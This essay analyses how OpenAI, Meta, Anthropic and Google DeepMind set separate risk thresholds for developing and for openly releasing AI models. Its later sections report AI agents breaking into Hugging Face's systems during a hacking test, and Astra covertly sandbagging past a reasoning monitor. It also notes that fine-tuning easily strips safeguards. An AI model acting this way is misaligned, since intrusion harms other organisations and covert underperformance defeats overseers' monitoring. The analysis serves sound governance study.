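# Separate Thresholds for Developing and for Releasing Open-Weight AI Models

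## Open weights and the points at which a developer can hold a model back

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have published such models. Many developers also have a written policy on the most serious risks their models might pose, and some of these policies set two limits. Once a model reaches the lower limit, the company may still train it and use it in-house but may not publish its weights. If the model reaches the higher limit, the company must stop developing it or continue only under special conditions.

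### What a person who downloads the weights can do

A language model turns text into numbers, performs a very long chain of arithmetic on them and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers that determine how this arithmetic runs. Setting them through training is expensive, but copying them afterwards costs almost nothing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" because most developers who publish weights keep back the training data or the full code. An outsider therefore cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but can use or alter it with the weights alone.

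Running an open-weight model takes little besides the weights and suitable hardware. The download page for *GLM-5.3*, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and gives a few lines of code that fetch the weights and start the model. Hardware is the main obstacle. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German AI site, puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes, which rules out an ordinary home computer but not a company, a university or anyone who rents a server.

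Anyone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model can use it on confidential documents without sending them to another firm, study its inner workings, or adapt it to a language that the developer neglected. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts these among the main benefits of openness, along with letting outsiders check a developer's claims about its model. Users do much of the adapting through fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples they choose.

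Downloaders can also remove or work around a model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a downloader can simply leave them out. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights take a little more work to remove. Researchers have tried to make them resist fine-tuning, but the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* reports that fewer than 100 training examples can reverse these techniques. Knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data is harder to put back, but Tse and colleagues note that a user can give the model the missing material when using it.

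The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most people who download a model will never try to remove its safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. But a single skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered copy for people without that skill to download. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

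### Why nobody can take publication back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. A repaired version would help only those who installed it.

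In a more drastic case in June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two models that Anthropic served to customers, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that the company could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If the weights had been public, Anthropic could not have carried out the order. Disabling a hosted model prevents users from doing further harm with it, though it does not undo harm they have already done.

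Licences offer little help. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it. So a developer that keeps its weights can still publish them later, but publication is irreversible.

### The stages of a model's life

A company can hold a model back at several points between the start of training and publication. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026 version) defines useful terms for them. Meta uses "development" for training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model before deployment or release, and defines five types of deployment. The table gives Meta's definition of who has access at each stage. The other two columns follow from who holds the weights.

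| Stage | Who can reach the model | Safeguards that still work | Can the developer reverse the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | The staff who train and test it | Access limits and protection of the weights; trained refusals may not exist yet | Yes, by halting the training and locking away or deleting the weights |
| Internal deployment | Company personnel only | Whatever the company applies to its own staff: refusals, filters, logging | Yes, by ending staff access |
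| Limited deployment | A limited set of vetted outside parties | The same, plus the choice of partners | Yes, if the partners hold no copy of the weights |
| Controlled deployment | A small percentage of product users | Refusals, filters, monitoring, blocked accounts | Yes |
| Closed release | The general users of the company's products | The same, on a much larger scale | Yes |
| Open release | Anyone with the hardware | Only what the developer built into the weights, until someone trains it away | No |

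A closed release, as Meta defines it, is a form of hosted release, in which outsiders use a model through an app or an API (a connection through which other software sends requests) while the developer keeps the weights. Controlled deployment is a small trial of a hosted release. Limited deployment may or may not be hosted, because Meta's definition does not specify whether the vetted parties only use the model or receive a copy. If they receive a copy, the developer's ability to reverse the deployment depends on those parties acting in good faith and keeping the copy secure.

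The "yes" in the last column is also limited, because a thief who copied the weights during training or internal use can still run and spread them like any downloader after the developer ends access. Ending access also does not repair damage that a model has already caused inside the company. Meta expects chemical, biological and cyber harm to come mostly from hostile use of released models. However, it considers loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system, about equally likely in any type of deployment, including internal deployment.

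Developers can skip stages, and some move through them quickly. KIberblick reports that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 but withheld the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. On ExploitBench, a test of attacking such flaws, it scored 54.4, up from its predecessor's 24.4. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, write that vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, followed by broader access and an API, and finally the release of the weights. The weights came out on August 28, so for two weeks GLM-5.3 was a withheld model, meaning one that its developer had trained and kept but had decided not to release as open weights yet.

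### Safety frameworks and thresholds

Developers govern such decisions through policies called frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify, test for and contain catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Anthropic and OpenAI published early ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen leading developers have followed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the frameworks' common logic as "if-then": if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company must take certain precautions before it continues.

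The "if" is a threshold, which developers usually derive from a threat scenario, a concrete account of how a model could help bring about a disaster. Meta starts from an outcome it wants to prevent, such as mass casualties or large financial loss after an AI system finds and attacks unknown flaws in popular software. In the matching scenario, an AI system finds flaws that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find, and does so in far less time or for far less money. Meta then works out which "enabling capabilities" the model would need, here the ability to reliably find and exploit flaws in large, real codebases, and tests for them.

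The testing begins with simple puzzles in which the model must break into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. The model gets ten attempts at each. If its success rate stays below 75% in every category, Meta concludes that the model is not dangerous in this respect. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally treats the planned deployment as high-risk, holds it back, and moves on to harder trials, such as producing working attack code against a critical flaw in widely used software. The threshold is a judgement that the model would "substantially contribute" to the scenario. The scores are evidence for that judgement, so reaching 75% on the puzzles does not by itself mean that the model has crossed the threshold.

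Developers first assess how much harm a model could do without safeguards. They then estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes two kinds of threshold, applied in sequence. The first concerns dangerous abilities, and the second determines whether the company may deploy the model or train it further after adding safeguards.

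This distinction matters greatly for open weights because the same model can be acceptable as a hosted service but unacceptable as a download. If a model can write effective attack code, a developer offering it through an API can train it to refuse, screen its answers and close the accounts of people who probe it. Together, these measures may reduce the residual risk to a tolerable level. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer rely on screening or account closures, and the refusals may not last, so the residual risk rises towards the level without safeguards. Meta accounts for this in its tests by assuming that attackers can only send cleverly worded requests to a hosted model, but that some can also retrain an openly released one.

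### The release threshold, the development threshold and the gap

The release threshold is the level of assessed risk at which a developer, under its framework, bars a release or attaches conditions to it. The development threshold is the level at which the developer stops further development or attaches conditions to that. When the release threshold is lower, there is a gap between the two. If *r* is a model's assessed risk, *R* the release threshold and *D* the development threshold, the gap contains every model for which *R* ≤ *r* < *D*. The company may develop these models but may not openly release them. In practice, developers mostly use named tiers instead of numbers and assess each kind of danger separately, so a model can be harmless in biology but still fall in the gap because of its hacking skills.

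Suppose a company trains a model to write and repair software, and the model also gets better at breaking into software as training proceeds. An early version fails even simple puzzles. It is below both thresholds, so the company may continue training it and publish its weights.

Some months later the model could guide an unskilled criminal through an attack on a hospital network if someone removed its safeguards. Training it further in a secure setting does not yet threaten a catastrophe, so this version falls between the release threshold and the development threshold. The company may continue developing it, let its own engineers use it, and perhaps offer it as a hosted service if filters and monitoring make the residual risk low enough, but it does not release the weights. Release could become acceptable without any change in the model's abilities. The company might find safeguards that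 survive fine-tuning, or other developers might publish equally capable models, which would reduce the marginal risk (the risk that this release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible).

A still later version can plan and carry out attacks by itself, and the company can no longer rule out that it will do so during training or that someone will steal it. The model is now above both thresholds, so the company cannot publish it and must either halt development or meet the framework's conditions for continuing. Frameworks differ on whether development must halt, and they change over time. In 2025, Meta's measures for its two upper tiers were "Stop" and "Do not release", and the 2026 revision replaced both with conditions for proceeding.

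If the two thresholds were the same, there would be no middle case, and a company could publish any model it was allowed to build. This raises the question of whether a principle justifies the gap between them. The obvious candidate is that publication can't be reversed. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability because developers lose control of them after publication. But a model too dangerous for strangers may also be dangerous in its developer's hands, and a company that profits from using a model privately has a motive to set its development threshold high.

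The other question is who governs models that may be developed but not released. Outside researchers cannot examine their weights, and the public may not know they exist. Under Meta's framework, the company's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a model for deployment, including internal use.

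## How OpenAI separated the rule for deployment from the rule for development

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, contained an early version of the two-threshold rule, with one limit for deploying a model and a higher one for developing it further. It defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact", by any route, so the lower limit covered both a chatbot on the company's own servers and downloadable weights.

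### Two ceilings on one scale

OpenAI tracked four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and "model autonomy", which included the ability to self-copy or do AI research without human direction. It rated a model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical. In cybersecurity, a model rated low helped attackers only with side tasks such as translation. A model rated medium made skilled attackers much faster, for example by more than halving the time they needed for key tasks. One rated high could find and demonstrate valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help, or carry out a whole operation given a detailed strategy. One rated critical could produce working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or devise and execute a new kind of attack given only a goal.

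OpenAI planned to run the same tests on two versions of each model, one without safeguards and one with them. It would fine-tune some copies of the version without safeguards for the particular misuse it was testing. The score of the version with safeguards measured residual risk. OpenAI could deploy a model only if this score was medium or below, and could develop it further only if the score was high or below. A score above either limit in a single risk category was enough to trigger that limit.

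OpenAI could therefore go on training a model that still scored high with its safeguards on, but could not deploy it. The company also had to protect such a model against theft, for instance by restricting access to a short list of named people.

Both ceilings were somewhat flexible. OpenAI noted that restricting a model to trusted parties might count as a safeguard and lower its score from high to medium. Halting development at critical would still allow "safety-enhancing development". The development ceiling was meant to apply to a forecast, before the dangerous model existed. In an example scenario, staff discover a better way of prompting and forecast that a model will reach critical in cybersecurity when its training ends in six months. OpenAI then stops training the model until safeguards can keep its score at high, and asks an outside auditor to confirm this if it can find a qualified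 one.

Scoring a model with its safeguards in place suited deployment better than development. If that model refuses to write attack code, customers will struggle to get any. But the company still has the version without refusals, which a thief or careless employee could use, so a good score for the safeguarded version is weak evidence about danger in the lab. OpenAI added, in a single sentence, that it would need "dependable evidence" that a critical model would not start critical-level tasks unless told to, but it did not specify a test for this.

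The blog post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed the framework but objected that the critical thresholds seemed too high, since a mistake there could be fatal. OpenAI kept the two ceilings for more than a year and restated them in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025).

### From ceilings to conditions

Two months later OpenAI replaced them. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical, and three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its abilities significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It reaches Critical if it opens a new kind of route to such harm, with no ready precedent.

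| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the levels describe | Risk, measured without safeguards and again with them | What the model can do without safeguards |
| Condition for deployment | The score with safeguards is medium or below | If the model is High or above, safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | The score with safeguards is high or below | If the model is Critical, safeguards meet the same test during development; until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards, it halts |
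| How OpenAI checks the safeguards | It repeats the capability tests on the safeguarded model | It compiles a report on each safeguard and how well it works |

In 2023, safeguards could lower a model's score, and OpenAI accepted more remaining risk during development (high) than after release (medium). Since 2025, safeguards have not changed a model's level, which determines when OpenAI's duties begin. The wording for the risk that may remain is now the same for development and release, and the two rules differ instead in how capable a model must be before OpenAI has to reduce the risk.

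Both versions allowed the company to go ahead if its safeguards were good enough, but the new one removed the fixed level that a safeguarded model had to reach. "Sufficiently" is a matter of judgement. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Leadership appoints the panel's members and can decide without them, although the board can reverse the decision. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible, but complained that the sections on safeguards contain almost nothing about how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

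OpenAI had a fair reason for dropping the old check, which it called "flawed". The new reports treat malicious users and misaligned models, which pursue harmful actions of their own accord, as separate problems. Refusals and account bans address malicious users. For misaligned models, OpenAI lists measures that also work during development, such as limiting the model's internet access and having another AI system monitor it.

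Some duties inside the company start at High. A High model needs strong security for its weights during development, and one that is High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. For a Critical model, OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It had no Critical model at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one.

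OpenAI also changed the Critical threshold, which governs development, making it stricter in cybersecurity and looser in biology. In cybersecurity, Critical had required a model to attack flaws in "all software projects". It now requires this for "many hardened real-world critical systems", which a less capable model can do. In biology, the 2023 version counted a model as Critical if it enabled anyone to create a known weapon. The 2025 version drops that clause and treats help for novices with known weapons as High.

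OpenAI also uses an argument from marginal risk to allow itself to relax its safeguards for High and Critical models. It may do so if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, provided that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI announces it, and that OpenAI remains more protective than the other developer.

The 2025 version has no separate threshold for open weights. Publishing the weights of an existing model can count as a new deployment that needs its own assessment, and OpenAI says its tests should then include fine-tuning. The same rule could therefore allow OpenAI to offer a model as a service but not to release its weights.

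### Astra, the first model at Critical

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026, to a model then called Astra and later released as GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had.

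Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of attacking known flaws on which GLM-5.3 had scored 54.4. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found and used two zero-days, flaws the software's makers did not yet know about.

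Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are strong evidence that Astra can attack well-defended software through unknown flaws. It is less clear whether a few products amount to "many" critical systems, or whether the attacks covered flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI presented its conclusion as a judgement on the evidence as a whole. The rating was cautious in that it brought the company extra duties and delay.

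OpenAI tightened its controls before the final rating. From August 7 it required isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection and encryption of the weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It paused internal work that did not meet these requirements, and many of those workloads were still paused eleven days later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models also had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use them widely as coding agents.

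It is hard to tell whether this satisfied the 2025 rule. OpenAI had committed to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified Critical-level safeguards. It halted the work that did not meet the new controls and continued the rest. This complied with the rule if the controls it introduced in August were the Critical standard. But the framework's appendix sets out safeguards only for High, and OpenAI's posts on Astra list measures and aims without a measurable bar for Critical. For example, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems. Outsiders can see that the company did much more than before, but they have no standard fixed in advance to check it against. OpenAI had also not published the update it had expected to make before any model reached Critical.

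### Why OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI released the model on September 3. The 2025 framework allows the release of a model rated Critical, but requires sufficient safeguards during development as well as before deployment. OpenAI judged that its safeguards met this requirement.

Part of OpenAI's case concerned malicious users. In its tests of requests designed to get around a model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of those seeking forbidden help with cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59%. Separate filters screen the traffic, and the model is more restrictive with accounts that look risky. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

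The rest concerned what the model might do unprompted. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI recreated the situation by giving Astra very hard tasks from the same test and a chance to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of trials, and Astra never did. For the released model, OpenAI also added monitors that read its reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

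Nearly all of this depends on OpenAI keeping the weights private, so its argument supports releasing a Critical model as a hosted service but not publishing the model's weights.

The system card also contains evidence against relying on the monitors. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. This matters because a developer can't apply a capability threshold without knowing what the model can do. OpenAI rated Astra below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement partly because of its results on tests that a model could in principle fail on purpose.

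The finding is about what Astra can do when told to. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules. But six days after the release, OpenAI amended the card to say that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting.

### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced a new framework before it released Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, said the company would revise its existing framework to bring its safeguards together "across training and deployment". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the existing framework, which mostly dated from 2023.

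The Hugging Face break-in had exposed a different problem. Fortune (2026) reports that it involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Astra was not involved. OpenAI had rated Sol High in cybersecurity, one level below where the framework's strictest development rules begin, so a model under the development threshold had helped to attack another company during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Lowering the threshold would not by itself have fixed that mistake, because any threshold depends on assessing the model correctly.

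OpenAI has since published parts of a new approach. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from trial and reward. If OpenAI adopted this as a rule, it would place conditions on every such run, whether or not the model was near Critical. OpenAI wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, arranges OpenAI's safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment for external deployment. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework.

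OpenAI also has a newer, similarly named document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) said in announcing it that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic model risks, at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. In both accounts, separate leaders are responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*).

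### One capability level with two standards

Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead separated the rules for securing a model from the rules for deploying it. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a dangerous capability could trigger both a security standard and a deployment standard. The security standard set how well the company must protect the weights from theft, and the deployment standard set how well it must prevent misuse by people with access to the model. A model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make biological or chemical weapons needed both. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, likewise matches its "critical capability levels" with security and deployment measures.

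Under this design, a company may keep a model and continue working on it once it has secured the weights well enough, but it may not offer the model to the public until it can also stop users from misusing it. This creates a gap between development and deployment without a second, higher capability level. The gap closes when the deployment safeguards improve enough, even if the model stays the same.

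A security standard also implies a limit on releasing open weights, even if the company does not state one. If a model is so dangerous that its weights must be protected from theft, publishing them would make them available to the people the security is meant to keep out. The level at which strong security begins is therefore also a release threshold for open weights, while a hosted release remains possible under the deployment standard.

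Since 2025 OpenAI's framework has had some of this structure too, because its High level requires both security controls and deployment safeguards. The main difference is that OpenAI has a further level, Critical, where the conditions on development become stricter.

OpenAI has acknowledged other companies' work, but none of these acknowledgements concerns the split between deployment and development. In 2023 it credited companies that had published responsible scaling policies, and in 2025 it noted that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's updated policy. It also wrote that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Like OpenAI, Meta assesses each danger separately, considers the risk that remains after safeguards, and leaves the final decision to its own executives. Meta's 2025 tiers, "Do not release" and "Stop",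 applied at the same two stages as OpenAI's 2023 ceilings. OpenAI published first, but that alone does not show that Meta took the idea from it.

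## Meta's high and critical tiers, from 2025 to the 2026 revision

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 sorted models into three tiers, labelled "Release", "Do not release" and "Stop development" (Meta, 2025). The last two labels are blunter than OpenAI's. In April 2026, Meta kept the three tiers but rewrote the instructions for the upper two.

### The three tiers of February 2025

Meta assigned each model a tier based on how much the model would help someone carry out one of the framework's threat scenarios, which then covered cyberattacks, large-scale fraud, and chemical and biological weapons.

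| Tier | Which models belong to it | Who may have access | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Models that would not give significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Depends on the release strategy | Releases the model |
| High | Models that give significant uplift towards a threat scenario but do not enable anyone to carry it out | A core research team, with protection against hacking and theft | Does not release the model; adds safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate |
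| Critical | Models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, if Meta cannot mitigate that risk "in the proposed deployment context" | A small number of experts, with protection as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | Stops development until it has found adequate safeguards |

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to carry out a harmful task, compared with the other tools available. Meta's uplift studies compare people who have the model with a control group that has only textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Meta set no figure for "significant" uplift because it thought the science of testing could not yet support one. It left the final assessment to senior staff.

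Under Meta's test, a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. One of Meta's scenarios was long-running fraud, in which scammers win their victims' trust before taking their money. A model that wrote more convincing messages might give a gang of scammers significant uplift. It would uniquely enable the scenario only if it could run the whole fraud, from the first message to moving the money, for much less than such services cost on the black market, and if the gang had no other way to do this.

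Both standards therefore depended on what else was available. If another company had already published a model that could run the fraud, Meta's model would no longer be indispensable. It might not give significant uplift either, since the control group could use the other company's model. Meta's model could then drop from critical to moderate without changing. Unlike OpenAI's similar allowance for other developers' releases, this adjustment was part of the definitions and needed no announcement.

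"Do not release" covered more than publishing weights, because Meta's definition of release included use in its own products and even internal deployment. Elsewhere, though, Meta promised only not to release high-tier models "externally". Only a core research team could have access to a high-tier model, so Meta could not have put one into WhatsApp until safeguards had lowered the risk. Filters and monitoring could lower the risk to moderate only if the model was hosted, so Meta could still end up able to offer a hosted model but not to publish its weights.

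### When the release plan decides whether development stops

Suppose Meta has trained a model that can run the whole fraud by itself, which no other tool can do, and plans to publish the weights. Meta's safeguards would stop working once the weights were public. Meta therefore cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context, so the model is critical and Meta stops developing it.

Suppose Meta drops its plan to publish the model and offers it only through its own app. If its filters and monitoring mitigate the risk there, the model no longer meets the definition of critical, even though the model and the files on Meta's servers have not changed. Under the wording of the 2025 table, a developer could therefore move a model out of the critical tier by planning a hosted release instead of an open one. If the filters were not good enough, it could limit the planned release further,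 to a few trusted partners or its own staff.

It is unclear which tier such a model would then belong to. The high tier covered only models that did not enable any threat scenario, and this one does. Presumably Meta would have reassessed it with the safeguards in place and treated it as moderate if they worked.

It makes sense to consider the planned deployment when deciding whether to deploy, but as a rule for development, the test can be too lenient or too strict. A plan to host the model doesn't show that further training is safe, because someone could still steal the weights. If the planned publication is the only source of danger, stopping development is unnecessary because Meta can cancel the publication and continue training.

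A company with no safe way to use a model has little reason to make it more powerful. That could justify the rule only if the company had to consider every possible use, but the definition mentions only the proposed one. In the 2026 version, Meta argued instead that protecting such a model against theft and misuse requires such tight limits on access that the wider team could no longer work on it. That may be true, but how tight the limits need to be depends on what someone could do with the stolen weights, which Meta's release plan does not affect.

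The 2025 stop on development was also not necessarily permanent. Meta would first pause development and look for other obstacles between the threat scenario and a catastrophe. If it found one, it would add a scenario for that obstacle to the framework and reassess the model, which could move the model down to the high tier. If it found none, it would keep development paused until it had adequate safeguards.

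### What Meta changed in April 2026

In version 2, dated April 7, 2026, Meta replaced "Stop" at the critical tier with "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" at the high tier with "Deploy with mitigations". According to the change log, Meta can now proceed at every tier if validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

Meta also replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" as the main standard. A model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it, so it no longer has to be indispensable. This changed the critical tier more than the high tier, where Meta had already required only significant uplift.

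A model can now be classed as critical because of risks during development, if continuing to train it or building tools around it could itself substantially contribute to a threat scenario. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta's examples include theft of the weights, internal use and autonomous actions by the model.

A model can also become critical because of its planned deployment. Much as in the 2025 definition, this happens when the deployment would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed context. Meta now also includes new kinds of catastrophic risk whose likelihood or severity it cannot estimate or limit.

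The development test closes the gap in the 2025 version by giving Meta a reason to restrict training regardless of how it plans to release the model. If thieves could use a half-trained model to make a weapon, the model would stay in the critical tier even if Meta switched from an open release to a hosted one.

Version 2 also changes what separates the high and critical tiers. In 2025, a critical model was a more dangerous version of a high one. Now a model is high if it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe once Meta deploys it, and critical if it could already do so during development. The models between the two thresholds are therefore largely those that become dangerous only when people outside Meta can use them. This fits the usual argument for having two thresholds better than the 2025 scale did.

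The deployment test still has its old weakness. A model that is critical only because Meta plans to publish it can drop to high if Meta decides to host it instead. The test is also in tension with Meta's statement that the tiers reflect risk before safeguards, because it requires Meta to decide whether safeguards would work.

Meta's conditions for continuing to develop a critical model are not entirely consistent either. Its table allows development "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels", but does not define "acceptable". In the accompanying text, Meta commits to continuing only if it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The condition in the text is much clearer, and is the one outsiders could reasonably hold the company to.

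### How the same model can receive different ratings

Meta rates a model separately for each way it might deploy it, and tests the model more extensively when users would have more freedom. In cybersecurity, it tests the base model for internal use and ongoing development. For release through an app or API, it also tests the model with relevant tools and scaffolding (software that helps a model work through a task in many steps). If Meta plans to publish the weights or let API customers fine-tune the model, it also does its own fine-tuning to find out how capable an attacker could make the model.

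The first screen is the set of simple hacking puzzles with the 75% limit. Meta measures pass@10, the probability that a model solves a puzzle at least once in ten independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The screen is fairly cautious, because a model reaches the limit when it solves a typical puzzle in only about 13% of attempts.

If a model reaches the limit, the provisional high rating applies only to the deployment Meta was testing. The rating becomes final if the model succeeds reliably in the harder trials. These include writing working attack code and, within ten attempts, completing a break-in to a realistic corporate network without setting off any alarms.

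An imaginary coding model solves 60% of the simple puzzles in its best category within ten attempts without tools. With tools, it solves 85% and can reliably write working attacks on critical flaws in popular software. After fine-tuning on examples of attacks, it can quickly and cheaply find and exploit flaws that would take experts months to find, which no other available model or tool can do. Filters and monitoring would prevent nearly all misuse of a hosted version, but nothing would stop people from retraining a published one. In this example, further training poses no danger while the model stays inside Meta.

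| Planned use | February 2025 version | April 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Not critical, if limits on staff access are adequate safeguards; development continues | Moderate or lower, because 60% is below the limit; staff may use it |
| Hosted | Not critical, because filters and monitoring work; Meta may offer it once the risk is moderate | High; Meta may offer it once validated safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
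| Open weights | Critical; development stops until Meta finds adequate safeguards | Critical because of the planned deployment; Meta may publish it or develop it further only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |

Despite the new labels, the results are similar. In both versions, the model is critical only if Meta plans to publish it, so Meta could continue development by changing the plan.

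The versions differ more if another company publishes an equally capable model. Meta's model would then no longer uniquely enable the attacks, so it would leave the critical tier under both versions. Under the 2025 version, Meta could rate it moderate and publish it if it gave little uplift beyond the other company's model. Under the 2026 version, it could still be a material factor in an attack, in which case it would be rated high and Meta could publish it only with safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

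Meta also changed its point of comparison. In 2025, it compared the cost of AI-assisted cyberattacks with black-market prices. The 2026 scenarios compare their cost or speed with what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", so another company's AI model should not make Meta's look less dangerous. But Meta did not apply this change throughout the document, because the control group in its definition of uplift studies still has access to existing AI models.

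As the internal row of the table shows, Meta uses its mildest cyber test both for internal use and for deciding whether development is safe. This is a weakness in the new procedure because a thief could fine-tune stolen weights as easily as a user could fine-tune downloaded ones, and employees may also give the model tools. Elsewhere in the framework, Meta promises to test models with the tools available in the planned deployment, so its testers may do more than the cyber section requires. If they don't, Meta could rate a model as moderate for internal use even though a thief could make it highly capable of cyberattacks.

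### Did the revision make the framework weaker?

Meta's deletions support the view that it abandoned its firm limits. In 2025, Meta wrote that it would "stop development" if a model reached the critical tier and it could not mitigate the risk. In the matching sentence of version 2, it promises only to follow the measures in its table, which no longer include a stop. Meta also removed the automatic pause. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta's announcement, described version 2 as "significantly updated and more rigorous" and did not mention these removals.

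But the old limits were not that firm. The 2025 version already let Meta release a high model after lowering its risk with safeguards, and resume work on a critical model once adequate safeguards were in place. And if Meta may now continue only when certain conditions hold, it must still stop when they do not. The main loss is that pausing is no longer the default. In 2025, an employee who found that a model had become critical had a clear instruction to pause first and investigate afterwards. Now someone has to decide that the conditions for continuing do not hold, possibly in the middle of an expensive training run.

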